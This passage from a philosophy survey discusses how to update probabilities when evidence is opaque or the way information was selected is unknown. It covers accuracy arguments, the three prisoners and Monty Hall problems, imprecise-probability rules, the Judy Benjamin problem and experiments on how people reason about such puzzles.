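| Low | Low or normal | 1/2 |
| Normal | Normal | 1 |
| High | Normal or high | 1/2 |

The relation is transitive, so whenever the operator observes something, she also observes that she has observed it. But two of her information sets overlap without either containing the other. Her probability of normal pressure starts at 1/3 and rises whatever the gauge shows. Before looking at the gauge, she will refuse a bet that wins her £3 if the pressure is normal and loses her £2 if it is not. After looking, she will accept it. Over 300 such bets, she can expect to win £300 and lose £400.

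### The argument from accuracy

Many philosophers judge an updating rule by the expected accuracy of the probabilities it produces. A common measure is the Brier score, which gives a probability p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the proposition is true and p² if it is false. This score is strictly proper, which means that when expected scores are calculated using a given set of probabilities, that set does better than any other. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that conditioning on what one learns maximises expected accuracy under any strictly proper score.

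Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that their proof assumes that the propositions the agent might learn form a partition, and that the agent is certain that anything it learns will be true. Schoenfield proves that both assumptions hold exactly when the agent is certain that the observation process is reliable and persistent, meaning that for each E it might learn, it will learn E if and only if E is true.

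This is a strong requirement. Someone about to turn on the radio may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it may also rain there without her hearing of it. We could say instead that she learns that the radio reports rain, but the radio may report rain while she hears only static. We could also say that she learns that she has the experience of hearing the report, but people miss features of their own experience too. She might hear the newsreader's British accent without noticing it.

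Schoenfield then drops both assumptions. Let E* be the proposition that E is the strongest thing the agent learns. The agent learns exactly one strongest proposition (or nothing, which counts as learning a trivial proposition), so the E* propositions form a partition even if the facts themselves overlap. A rule that tells the agent what to believe after learning each E assigns one set of probabilities to each cell of the partition. The expected score is a sum over the cells, so we can maximise it one cell at a time. Within a cell, the worlds have their prior probabilities given E*, and under a strictly proper score those are the best probabilities to adopt. So the best rule is to move to P(H|E*). Schoenfield calls this "conditionalization*", a name taken from Hutchison.

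If the guest conditions on the facts he learns, his penalty is 0 when he is sober and 0.25 when he is drunk, an average of 0.125. If he conditions on having learned them, his penalty is 0 in both cases because he is certain of the truth.

Matthias Hild had reached the same rule in 1998 with an argument about betting. In a version for the guest, he bets 25p at even odds, before he drinks, that he will get drunk, which he considers fair. If he does get drunk, a bookmaker sells him a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if he is sober. He considers this fair too, because his probability of being sober is still 1/2. He loses 25p either way. If he stays sober, he loses the first bet, and if he gets drunk, he wins 25p but spends 50p on a worthless ticket. The bookmaker has to know that the guest is drunk, but the guest could have foreseen the loss before his first glass.

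Conditioning on E* means becoming certain of it, so Schoenfield's result requires anyone who learns something to be certain of having learned it. Many philosophers reject this requirement. Those who think that a rational person can be uncertain what her evidence is are called externalists, and their opponents are called internalists. Schoenfield does not choose between them, but concludes that externalists must give up the idea that the rational rule is the one with the highest expected accuracy. Das, in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, finds the same tension in accuracy arguments for a related rule. Carr argues that such arguments rely on a form of consequentialism about belief, and that a theory of accuracy without it can let rational people doubt their own rationality.

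Aaron Bronfman had already objected to a similar rule. In his view, we should compare only the procedures that an agent can competently carry out, and an agent who sometimes learns E without realising it cannot competently condition on E*. One of Schoenfield's two main replies is that this restriction has odd results if it depends on what agents believe they can do. Suppose a parent believes that she cannot help being certain that her child is the best player on the team. She is wrong about this, and could judge the evidence perfectly well. But every procedure she thinks she can follow ends in certainty, so the restriction would require her to be certain.

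The other reply is that the theory concerns ideal processing of information. Conditioning on E already requires an ideal agent to draw every logical consequence of E, which no human can do. Conditioning on E* requires one more operation, attaching the label "I learned that" to what one has learned. This is a good answer for a program, which can treat an empty message as an input like any other. It is less convincing for the guest, because the alcohol he needs to detect also stops him from attaching the label.

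### Planning to follow a rule and following it

Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, extend Bronfman's worry by including the agent's mistakes in the calculation. They let an agent plan to follow any rule, then score the plan by the beliefs the agent would actually end up with.

In one of their examples, a woman is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. She always recognises her friend, but when she sees the stranger she can't tell who it is. She can't work out the answer by asking herself whether she feels sure, because she is no better at recognising this feeling than at recognising people. When she is unsure who it is, she is also unsure whether she is unsure. So when the stranger comes in, she guesses without knowing that she is guessing, and half the time she responds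 as she had planned to respond to her friend.

The table gives the average Brier penalty for four plans, first if she could carry them out perfectly and then with her mistakes.

| Planned probability that it is her friend | Carried out perfectly | With her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 whoever comes in | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 for the friend, 1/2 for the stranger | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 1 for the friend, 0 for the stranger | 0 | 0.250 |
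| 2/3 for the friend, 0 for the stranger | 0.056 | 0.167 |

The second plan is to condition on the facts learned. In practice it does worse than ignoring the person at the door, because a quarter of the time it makes her certain of something false. The third plan is to condition on E*. It would be perfect if she could follow it, but because she makes mistakes, it is no better than learning nothing. Isaacs and Russell prove that the last plan is the best, and not only on the Brier score.

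The 2/3 comes from counting. In 200 meetings, she sees her friend 100 times and gives the "friend" response each time. She sees a stranger the other 100 times and gives the same response on 50 of them. So she gives the "friend" response 150 times, and 100 of those times it is her friend. She gives the other response only to strangers, so when she gives it, her probability that it is her friend should be 0. Oddly, the best plan is to be certain when she meets a stranger, whom she identifies correctly only half the time, and unsure when she meets her friend, whom she always recognizes.

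Isaacs and Russell reach a different result for the unmarked clock. In their version the pointer has twelve equally likely positions, and an observer who looks guesses the right position or one of its two neighbours, with probability 1/3 each. The penalty is the sum of the squared errors for all twelve positions, and it averages 11/12 for an observer who does not look. Planning to be certain of the exact position raises the average to 4/3, because the observer will be certain of the wrong position two times out of three. The best plan is to give probability 1/3 to each of the three positions within one step of the pointer, which lowers the average to 2/3. This is ordinary conditioning on the fact that the pointer lies in that range.

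Coarsening at random (CAR) explains why conditioning on the fact works for the clock but not in the café. A guess of 2 means that the pointer is at 1, 2 or 3. This guess has a chance of 1/3 at each of those positions, so CAR holds. In the café, the "friend" response has a chance of 1 for the friend and 1/2 for the stranger, so CAR fails.

Gallow reaches a similar rule with a parable. A person in a closed room sees a number from 1 to 4 on a screen and tries to press the button with the same number. Each button changes her beliefs in a way she chose beforehand. Her hands shake, so she sometimes presses a neighbouring button without noticing, and she cannot see what her beliefs have become. Gallow asks which beliefs each button should produce.

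Suppose that all four numbers are equally likely, and that she presses the right button 80% of the time and each neighbour 10% of the time. Button 2 should then give a probability of 80% to the screen having shown 2, and 10% each to 1 and 3. It should also leave her unsure which button she pressed, with 66% for button 2, 16% each for buttons 1 and 3, and 2% for button 4. In general, let T_f be the proposition that experience taught her f, and U_e the proposition that she made the update she had planned for e. Gallow's rule is

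new probability of H = Σ_f P(H|T_f) × P(T_f|U_e)

If the observer is certain to press the right button, P(T_e|U_e) is 1 and the rule becomes conditioning on T_e, as Schoenfield recommends. The rule has the form of the weighted average that Yablo proposed in 2026, but Gallow's observer can work out the weights before she looks. In a model by Schwarz, an agent with an imperfect temperature sensor uses another average of this kind. The agent becomes certain only of an "imaginary" proposition that stands for the state of its sensor, and not of anything about the temperature.

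Isaacs and Russell say that, in cases like the café, nothing plays the usual role of evidence. They treat the guess only as a device for calculation, and the agent needs no opinion about it. But their best plans can also be read as an extension of Hutchison's rule. In the café, 2/3 is the probability that it is her friend given the event that triggers the response. She may never learn that this event has occurred, but someone who knows how she makes mistakes can condition on it in advance and choose the response accordingly. Isaacs and Russell compare the task to designing a robot.

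Some kinds of fallibility have no such solution. In their last example, a woman's brother is a finalist in a music competition, and winning would give him a 90% chance of a place at a famous school. She is so emotionally involved that she can only be certain he will get in, certain he will not, or undecided at 50%. If he wins, being certain he will get in has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1 and being undecided has a penalty of 0.25, so she should be certain. On a logarithmic score, certainty in a falsehood has an infinite penalty, so she should stay undecided. All strictly proper scores agree on the best plan for the café and the clock, but here the best plan depends on the score.

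### Conditioning on evidence one cannot recognise

In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) defends the ordinary rule of conditioning on E. He calls evidence opaque if the agent was not certain beforehand that it would learn E exactly when E was true. His main example is a person who opens her eyes and seems to see a hand. On the externalist view, she learns that she has a hand if the hand is real, but only that she seems to see one if a demon is deceiving her. That weaker proposition is true in both cases, so she cannot work out from it which case she is in.

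Schoenfield's argument and the betting argument both show which plan is best before the agent learns anything. To establish what the agent should believe afterwards, they also need the premise that a rational agent will carry out the plan. Zendejas Medina accepts this only if the agent has learned that the plan's condition holds. Suppose a poker player plans to raise the bet if she has the best hand. She does have it, but she can't see the other players' cards, and their behaviour suggests that she is losing. Her plan doesn't require her to raise. Similarly, the guest may have planned to conclude that he is drunk if he learns nothing. When he is drunk, the condition holds, but he has not learned that it does.

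The agent has learned E, so it should carry out the best plan for E. Zendejas Medina argues that learning E gives no reason to revise that plan, because it rules out none of the worlds in which E is true. He then proves that the best plan for E is to condition on E, using one argument based on accuracy and another based on bets. Neither argument assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition.

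He thinks this also fits the ordinary idea of evidential support better. The fact that it is raining hardly supports the claim that somebody has evidence about the weather, but conditioning on having learned that it is raining makes the claim certain. The rule may leave an agent unsure what it requires, but he replies that most externalists never expected rational norms to give guidance in every case.

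The defence applies only to agents who have learned E and nothing stronger. It does not cover the prisoner who hears that b will die and conditions on that fact alone, because he has also learned that the jailer said so. The operator is such an agent, but if she conditions on what the gauge has shown her, she will still lose £100 over 300 bets. If she could leave instructions with a colleague who knew exactly what she had been able to rule out, she would tell him to condition on that.

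Gallow's rule allows for an agent who may carry out its plan badly, while Zendejas Medina considers an ideal agent who lacks only information. They also disagree about the ideal agent. Under Gallow's rule, an agent who is certain of following its plan correctly is always certain what its evidence is. Zendejas Medina thinks such an agent can still be uncertain, because its evidence may not establish what that evidence is.

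### Planned self-deception

Salow objects that opaque evidence would let people plan to deceive themselves. Gallow illustrates this with a man who would like to believe he is popular, but whose probability for it is only 1/3. He asks a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under one of three cups. If he is popular, the ball goes under cup 2. If not, the friend tosses a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows him an empty cup, which is never cup 2.

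He will therefore learn either that the ball is not under cup 1 or that it is not under cup 3. If he conditions on that fact alone, his probability for cup 2, and so for being popular, rises to 1/2 in either case. Each fact removes half the probability that he is unpopular, so his odds of being popular double. He can repeat the procedure and reach 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, whether or not he is popular.

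The trick fails if he conditions on having been shown the cup. As long as the friend chooses at random when both cups are empty, the calculation is the same as for the three prisoners, and his probability stays at 1/3. To deceive himself, he must learn that cup 1 is empty without learning that he was shown it. Salow argues that nobody can deliberately bias an inquiry in this way, and that this strongly supports the internalist principle that we always have access to what our evidence is.

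Schwarz raises a related objection to the externalist's claim that someone who looks at a real apple learns that it is real, even though a wax one would look the same. Suppose you know that Schwarz has put a real apple on his desk if some obscure claim about physics is true, and a wax one if it is false. The claim is true, so the apple is real. If you learn by looking that it is real, your evidence now entails the claim about physics. Schwarz thinks it is obvious that looking at an apple could not settle such a question.

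An externalist might answer that the later belief is fine but the person shouldn't adopt it in advance. After seeing a cup, he doesn't know what his evidence is, and if somebody told him, his probability for being popular would return to 1/3. This suggests a principle, which Gallow adapts from Adam Elga, that one should defer to one's later self only after telling that self what its evidence is. Gallow finds this unconvincing because the person doesn't know beforehand which cup he will see, so he has no information that his later self lacks. If conditioning on the fact is rational, he can also work out beforehand that 1/2 will be the rational probability in either case, so he might as well adopt it at once.

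Gallow therefore keeps opaque evidence but gives up conditioning on it. Under his own rule, the average of the later probabilities, weighted by how likely each update is, always equals the prior, so nobody who follows it can plan to become more confident of being popular. In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow proposes another compromise. He accepts that people can fail to know what their evidence is, but holds that a rational person can never suspect this of herself, and so cannot base a plan on it.

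In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz considers an agent whose evidence comes to reveal less about its situation than it did before. He argues that the agent should keep the beliefs that the earlier evidence supported. Matching belief to the weaker evidence would make the agent less accurate, expose it to sure losses, and let it manipulate its own evidence.

Self-deception is sometimes impossible even when evidence is opaque. Gallow describes a player who tries to peek under one of the three cups during a game. She may see the ball, see an empty cup, or fail to see anything, which gives seven possible pieces of evidence about the ball. Several of these overlap, but whenever two positions of the ball are compatible with what she learns, she was equally likely to learn it in either position. This is CAR, and her later probabilities average out to her prior for every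 proposition about the ball. She can condition on "the ball is not under cup 1" without knowing that this is all she has learned, and still get the right answer. The friend who shows only cup 1 or cup 3, by contrast, reports one of two overlapping facts, and CAR cannot hold for such a pair.

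## Updating when the observation process is unknown

The player who peeks under a cup can rely on coarsening at random (CAR), but people who receive a message often do not know whether it holds. For example, a newspaper reader does not know which stories the editor rejected.

The three prisoners problem is a good test case because only one number is missing, the chance q that the jailer says "b" when prisoner a is going free. Once a has heard that b will die, his chance of going free is q/(1 + q). What should he believe if he has been told nothing about q?

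### A prior over the jailer's habits

One response is to give q a prior. Suppose a thinks the jailer is equally likely to name b whenever he can (q = 1) or to avoid naming b whenever he can (q = 0). The jailer says "b" with probability 2/3 if q = 1 and 1/3 if q = 0, so hearing "b" makes q = 1 twice as likely as q = 0. Given that answer, the chance that a goes free is 1/2 if q = 1 and 0 if q = 0, so the overall chance is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

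For any prior with mean m, the answer is m/(1 + m), provided that a's opinion about q does not depend on who goes free. A mean of 1/2 gives 1/3, the same answer as when the jailer is known to toss a fair coin. Symmetry favours this mean, because a knows nothing that distinguishes b from c. But if he thinks there is a 30% chance that the jailer goes through the names alphabetically, and otherwise expects a coin toss, the mean is 0.65 and the answer rises to 39%.

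Gong and Meng (2021), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, object that neither the story nor the jailer's answer supports the assumption that he chooses fairly, however intuitive it seems. They also equate this assumption with coarsening at random (CAR), which lets statisticians ignore why data are missing. That comparison is misleading, because CAR would require the jailer to say "b" whenever he truthfully could, so q would be 1.

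The prior on q, the probability that the jailer says "b" when a is going free, also affects how a should update on a second answer. Suppose a asks again and hears "b" again. If the jailer tosses a coin whenever he can name either b or c, he says "b" twice with probability 1/4 when a is going free and with certainty when c is, so a's chance falls to 1/5. If the jailer always names the same prisoner when he has a choice, and a has no idea which one, the second answer adds nothing and a's chance stays at 1/3. With a prior that spreads q evenly between 0 and 1, it is 1/4. All three priors have a mean of 1/2, so they all give 1/3 after the first answer, and a has no evidence for choosing between them.

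### Keeping every value of q

Prisoner a can avoid this choice by applying Bayes' theorem with each value of q and keeping all the results. If he hears "b", his chance of going free is between 0 and 1/2. If he hears "c", it is (1 − q)/(2 − q), which covers the same range. Either name therefore turns his precise belief of 1/3 into an interval from 0 to 1/2, an effect statisticians call dilation.

In a medical example from Gong and Meng, two patients, Oreta and Tang, take part in a trial. One will receive treatment I and the other treatment II, with both assignments equally likely. By symmetry, the chance that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2. Then Tang is assigned to treatment I. Nobody knows which treatment is better or how the two patients would respond, so the chance that Oreta will improve more could now be anything from 0 to 1.

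Prisoner a need not adopt the interval before asking, even though both answers lead to it. This predictability makes dilation seem absurd, but each end of the interval corresponds to a different q after "b" than after "c". If q is 1, a's chance is 1/2 after "b" and 0 after "c". If q is 0, it is 0 after "b" and 1/2 after "c". The intervals leave out this link between the two chances, which for any given q still average 1/3 when weighted by how likely each answer is.

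Dilation also makes it harder to act. Before asking the jailer, a would pay 20p for a ticket that pays £1 if he goes free, because he values it at 33p. Afterwards, he can only value it at somewhere between 0 and 50p, so he has no settled view on whether to buy it. Even rough knowledge of the jailer narrows the range a great deal. If a is sure that q is between 0.4 and 0.6, his chance of going free is between 29% and 37.5%.

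Two other rules for updating a set of probabilities each give a single probability that prisoner a goes free. Dempster's rule divides the largest probability that a goes free and the jailer says "b" (1/3) by the largest probability that the jailer says "b" (2/3), which gives 1/2. The geometric rule divides the smallest values of the same two probabilities (0 and 1/3), which gives 0.

| How a treats q | His chance after "b" | His chance after "c" |
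|---|---|---|
| A prior with mean 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Every value allowed | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The geometric rule | 0 | 0 |

As Gong and Meng explain, the last two rules make assumptions that cannot both be true. Dempster's rule in effect sets q to 1 if the jailer says "b" and to 0 if he says "c". An opponent can exploit this by buying the £1 ticket from a for 34p before the jailer speaks and selling it back for 49p afterwards. Whichever name the jailer says, a loses 15p, whether or not a goes free.

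Keeping the whole interval never leads to a sure loss of this kind, but it is the method most prone to dilation. Similarly, Wheeler (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities* that the theory of lower previsions avoids all the anomalies that Gong and Meng discuss except dilation. This theory describes beliefs by the prices at which someone would buy or sell a bet.

### When a test result is missing

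De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, use lower previsions to study an observer who knows which reports are possible in each world but not how likely they are. They prove that this observer can safely condition on the reported fact only if every world compatible with the report was certain to produce it, in which case CAR holds automatically. They conclude that, apart from these trivial cases, naive updating is never justified when the process is unknown. The prisoner's case fails the test because the jailer might have said "c" if prisoner a was going free.

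If the jailer is also free to say nothing, no state forces him to say "b", and the interval can become much wider. He might say "b" only when a is going free, or only when c is, so a's chance of going free after "b" can be anything from 0 to 1, and the prior probabilities of 1/3 no longer matter. The range is this wide only if every possible habit is allowed. If a is sure that the jailer would say "b" at least 90% of the time when c is going free, the upper limit falls to 1/1.9, or about 53%.

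De Cooman and Zaffalon's main application is diagnosis with missing results. In their opening example, 1% of patients have a disease and a test identifies them perfectly, but one patient's result is missing. Naive updating gives a 99% probability that she is healthy. But if the clinic loses only positive results, she must have the disease, and if it loses only negative ones, she must not have it. A doctor who knows nothing about how results go missing can conclude only that her probability of disease is between 0 and 1.

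The conservative updating rule is to consider each value the missing result might have had and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. Suppose a patient with a fever has a 90% chance of an infection if her blood test is positive and 60% if it is negative, and a fifth of patients with a fever test positive. If her result is missing, naive updating gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%. The conservative rule gives an interval from 60% to 90%. An infection is more likely than not whether the test was positive or negative, so the doctor can make the diagnosis without knowing why the result is missing.

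Now suppose that a negative test leaves only a 30% chance of an infection. Naive updating gives 42%, so the doctor concludes that the patient probably has no infection. The conservative rule gives a range of 30% to 90% and leaves the diagnosis open. Learning more about why results go missing may later rule out one of the diagnoses, but it will never make a diagnosis that the rule has excluded possible again.

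The rule still assumes that if the doctor knew the test result, learning that it had been missing would not change the probability she gives to an infection. This assumption would fail if a nurse skipped the blood test because the patient looked too ill. The chance of an infection could then be above 90%, outside the supposedly cautious interval.

The method can also be too cautious about decisions. In the Monty Hall puzzle, switching is never worse than staying, yet de Cooman and Zaffalon find that a contestant who knows nothing about q should remain undecided. They count switching as strictly preferred only if it is better for every possible value of q, and it is no better when q is 1. They add that the contestant "almost-prefers" to switch, since any payment, however small, would persuade him, but he has no reason to wait for one.

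### A game against whoever chooses the message

Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, look for a single set of probabilities that performs well whatever the observation process is. They imagine a game in which a quizmaster chooses among the true messages to make the contestant's predictions as bad as possible. The contestant chooses the probabilities that minimise the worst-case expected penalty.

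In their main example, the quizmaster rolls a fair die and must announce either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. He has a choice only when he rolls a 3 or a 4. If he announces the first set, naive conditioning gives each of its four numbers a probability of 1/4. But if he tosses a coin whenever he has a choice, then in 6,000 rolls he announces this set about 3,000 times: about 1,000 times each for 1 and 2, and about 500 times each for 3 and 4. The correct probabilities are then 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4.

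The contestant does not know that the quizmaster tosses a coin, but van Ommen and colleagues show that these probabilities are also the best against an unknown quizmaster. They use the logarithmic score, which sets a penalty of log₂(1/p) when the true result was given probability p. Naive conditioning always gives the true result a probability of 1/4, so its penalty is always 2. The robust probabilities have a penalty of about 1.58 when the result is 1, 2, 5 or 6, and about 2.58 when it is 3 or 4, whichever set the quizmaster announces. Their average penalty is therefore about 1.92, lower than that of naive conditioning, however the quizmaster chooses.

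For the logarithmic score, the best strategies satisfy a condition that van Ommen and colleagues call reverse CAR. This condition swaps the roles of worlds and messages in CAR, so a world must have the same probability after every message compatible with it. The numbers 3 and 4 are compatible with both messages, so each must keep its prior probability of 1/6. After the first message, 1 and 2 share the remaining 2/3.

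For the prisoners, this gives 1/3 again, because a's going free is compatible with both names. This matches the coin-toss answer, but the two differ if b and c have different chances of a pardon. Suppose that a goes free with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. If the jailer tosses a coin, a's chance is 1/2 after "b" and 1/4 after "c". The robust answer is 1/3 after either name, which would be correct if q were 1/4. Nothing in the story suggests this value, which is just the one that makes a's task hardest.

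The guarantee applies only to the average penalty, and the probabilities may still be wrong for the actual quizmaster. If he announces {1, 2, 3, 4} whenever he can, each of those numbers has probability 1/4 given that announcement, so the robust answer of 1/6 for a 3 is too low.

The best probabilities can also depend on the scoring rule. The logarithmic and Brier scores give the same best probabilities for the Monty Hall puzzle but can give different ones for very similar games, so a contestant may have to know how people will use his probabilities before he can state them. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that for certain families of messages, including those in Monty Hall, the same probabilities are best under every scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike.

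They accept that a sender rarely tries to be as uninformative as possible. A newspaper, for example, may choose stories to increase sales. They defend assuming the worst case as a way to limit losses when the process is unknown, and note that one can also read their results as recommending a particular prior over the quizmaster's choices.

### When it is safest to ignore the message

If a answers 1/3 whichever name he hears, he is in effect ignoring the name when he judges his own fate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2008) explains when this is the safest policy.

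We can make their example concrete with an inspector who knows that two thirds of a factory's parts are sound. A lamp beside each part shows red or green, but nobody has told her what the colours mean. She has to predict whether each part is sound. If she ignores the lamp and always predicts "sound", she will be wrong a third of the time whatever the colours mean.

Now suppose she looks at the lamp and considers every possible relation between the colours and the parts. Whether the lamp is red or green, the probability that the part is sound could be anything from 0 to 1. To protect herself against the worst case, she tosses a coin and is wrong half the time. She can foresee this, so she would pay someone to cover the lamp. Good's theorem about free information does not apply here, because it assumes a single probability distribution.

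Grünwald and Halpern trace the conflict to two different games against a bookmaker. In the first, the bookmaker decides how the colours relate to the parts before the lamp comes on, and the inspector should ignore the lamp. In the second, he decides this after seeing the colour, and she should toss a coin. The first game is the better model of a real lamp. If she prepares for the worst after each colour separately, she prepares for red to mean "faulty" and for green to mean "faulty". Either might be true, but not both, because only a third of the parts are faulty.

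Their theorem gives a general condition under which ignoring the observation achieves the lowest possible worst-case loss. The condition is that, for every probability distribution the observer allows for the thing she wants to predict, she also allows that the observation is independent of it. This is because, if the observation is independent, no policy that uses it can do better than the best policy that ignores it, and the policy that ignores it does equally well however the observation is related to the thing she wants to predict.

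Prisoner a meets this condition when the question is whether he will go free, because the jailer's answer is independent of his fate if q is 1/2. He can therefore keep his probability at 1/3 without believing that q is 1/2. His forecast will also be calibrated, because over many such cases he goes free a third of the time, whatever the jailer's habits.

The Monty Hall contestant cannot ignore the host in the same way, because he must choose a particular door and the host has just ruled one out. Ignoring the host would mean choosing each door with probability 1/3, and naive conditioning would mean choosing each closed door with probability 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern show that always switching is better than either. It wins two thirds of the time for every q, so a contestant who commits to a strategy in advance can decide to switch without knowing q.

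Ignoring the message wastes any information it contains. If the lamp is a perfect detector, the inspector who ignores it makes avoidable mistakes on a third of the parts. Ignoring the lamp makes most sense when she must decide without feedback. If she later finds out which parts were sound, she can keep a record and learn what the colours mean.

### Judgement without a protocol

Shafer doubts that a general rule exists for such cases. In his version of the prisoners problem, where Art hears that Carl will be released, Art may have no evidence about how the guard chooses between names. Shafer concludes that Art then cannot make a good Bayesian argument.

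His reason is that probabilities, in his view, primarily describe games of chance, in which the players know the long-run frequencies and the order in which they will learn the results. He sees a Bayesian argument about anything else as an analogy with such a game. The analogy is imperfect for unexpected news, which has no protocol, but it may still be persuasive if neither the person making the argument nor whoever supplied the information selected that information in a systematically biased way. The guard's answer fails this test because it always leaves Art among those who might die.

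Shafer would like to define "no systematic bias" more precisely, but the only obvious way he sees is to specify a random mechanism that selects the information. His example is choosing a partition at random, the procedure that guarantees CAR. But anyone who could specify the mechanism would already have the missing protocol.

He returned to the subject in 2021 in a published comment on an article by Gong and Meng, who argue that every precise probability model is part of a larger one that nobody has fully specified, and that no automatic rule can supply the missing details. Choosing an updating rule therefore takes judgement. Meng later said that choosing a prior or an updating rule requires a "leap of faith".

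Shafer welcomes this approach and relates it to the views of the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert. In 1767, he distinguished three kinds of subject: games of chance, where people can count equally likely cases; subjects such as insurance, where they learn the ratios from experience; and subjects such as medicine and law, where mathematical demonstration is rare or impossible. The jailer's habits would belong with insurance if prisoner a had a long record of his answers. Without one, they seem to belong with medicine and law.

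But Shafer asks when the judgement should take place. Gong and Meng begin their article with models whose updating rules are fixed in advance. If judgement only means choosing one of these rules, the rest of the reasoning is automatic. Shafer suggests that people may need judgement most after observing something unexpected, and he wants better methods for weighing evidence that nobody anticipated.

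This describes Art's position fairly, but he can't use it to decide what to believe or to check his judgement. Shafer's own theory of evidence, which he developed from Dempster's work, doesn't easily solve the problem either. When Gong and Meng apply its conditioning rule to the prisoners, the answer is 1/2 whichever name is given.

### Judy Benjamin's radio message

In a problem that Bas van Fraassen published in 1981, even the content of the message is hard to express as a fact. In the version McNamara (2024) gives in *Learning ‘If’*, a soldier, Judy Benjamin, has landed in unfamiliar territory that is half Red and half Blue. Each half has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Her captain then radios her that if she is in Red Territory, the probability that she is in the Headquarters area is 3/4. The radio goes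 dead before he can say more. What probability should she now give to being in Blue Territory?

Many people's first answer is 1/2, because the captain has told her only about the two parts of Red. Van Fraassen considered a method that chooses, among the probabilities that agree with the message, those closest to her old ones by a measure from information theory. This raises the probability of Blue to about 53%. The captain might instead be certain that, if she is in Red, she is in the Headquarters area. In this limiting case, which McCutcheon discusses, the method gives Blue a probability of 2/3, as ruling out Red's Second Company area would.

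Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, also considered the limiting case. He compared it with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a woman wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and cannot remember any earlier waking. He argued that the two problems have the same structure, so Red in the Judy Benjamin problem and heads in Sleeping Beauty should both have a probability of 1/3.

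Bovens and Ferreira (2010), in *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, reply that this argument makes the mistake Shafer identified in 1985. Judy should update on the fact that the captain sent this message out of all those he might have sent.

We can see the difference by inventing a protocol. Suppose the captain always sends a message of this form, naming either Headquarters or Second Company as the likelier area within Red. He is right for three quarters of the soldiers in Red. If a soldier is in Blue, the story doesn't determine which area the captain names, so let r be the chance that he names Headquarters. The table gives the expected counts for 800 soldiers.

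| Where the soldier is | Soldiers | Captain names Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Red, Headquarters area | 200 | 150 |
| Red, Second Company area | 200 | 50 |
| Blue | 400 | 400r |

Of the 200 soldiers in Red who hear "Headquarters", 150 are in the Headquarters area, so the message is accurate. If r is the fraction of soldiers in Blue who hear "Headquarters", the probability of Blue is 400r/(200 + 400r), or 2r/(1 + 2r). This is 1/2, the intuitive answer, if r is 1/2, and 2/3 if r is 1. Van Fraassen's 53% is correct if r is about 0.57. If the captain never names Headquarters to a soldier in Blue, r is 0 and Judy can be certain that she is in Red.

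She therefore has much the same choices as the prisoner. If her prior for r has a mean of 1/2, the probability of Blue is 1/2. If she allows every value of r, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Estimating r from the captain's message is no easier than estimating q from the jailer's answer.

McNamara instead looks for a rule that applies to the conditional itself. He treats "if you are in Red, you are in the Headquarters area" as a proposition that can be true or false even when Judy is in Blue, using a model that specifies which area she would be in if she were in Red. Applying a standard Bayesian rule for uncertain evidence to these finer possibilities raises the probability of Headquarters given Red to 3/4 and leaves the probability of Red at 1/2.

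This removes a technical objection to the intuitive answer, but Judy still doesn't know whether the captain's choice of message depended on where she was. McNamara also observes that learning a conditional should not always lower the probability of its "if" clause, and mentions a case where the probability seems to rise. Both can happen under the invented protocol, where the message makes Red less likely if r is above 1/2 and more likely if r is below it.

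## Experiments on whether people notice the difference

Judy Benjamin cannot know how her captain chose his message. In an experiment, the experimenter can tell people in advance how the information they receive will be chosen, then see whether they take this into account. Psychologists and economists have run many such studies, most famously with the Monty Hall problem.

### Staying and switching

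Burns and Wieth (2004), in *The collider principle in causal reasoning*, report that in 13 studies of the standard puzzle, an average of 85.5% of people stayed with their first door. Most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. Anyone who believes this sees no advantage in switching, and may stay to avoid the regret of giving up a winning door. Asking people for the probability as well as their choice is therefore more informative. Only 2% of Burns and Wieth's participants gave the correct probability for the standard puzzle.

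Burns and Wieth recast the puzzle as a competition because they suspected that people overlook the two causes of the host's action, the contestant's choice and the location of the car. In a similar version from the blog post *Josh Miller’s alternative, more intuitive, formulation of Monty Hall problem*, two of three tennis players are equally matched amateurs, and the third is a professional who always beats them. Someone bets on A, then B beats C. B was certain to win if B is the professional, but had only an even chance if A is, so the probability that B is the professional is 2/3. The probabilities are the same as for a host who chooses fairly, but people already know how a match eliminates a player.

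In four experiments, people did better with the competition versions and answered more questions about the process correctly. In one version 51% switched, but most people still gave 50% as the chance of winning. The blog post's author had guessed that people would choose the right player but get the probability wrong by being almost certain that B would win, not by answering 50%. In *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem*, playing a similar card game also made people more likely to switch but did not improve their understanding of the probabilities. A rise in switching is therefore weak evidence that people have taken the host's rule into account.

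### Three doors with unequal chances

In the standard puzzle, people who condition naively give the same answer as people who assume that any two remaining options are equally likely. To tell these groups apart, Burns (2017), in *Equiprobability principle or “no change” principle*, gave doors A, B and C prior probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. Participants read that the host knew where the car was and had to open an unchosen door with a goat behind it. They were to imagine that they had picked A and that the host had then opened either B or C. Burns analysed the answers of 266 students who had not seen a similar question before.

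| How people might reach the answer | Chance that switching wins if B stays closed | People (of 115) | Chance that switching wins if C stays closed | People (of 151) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
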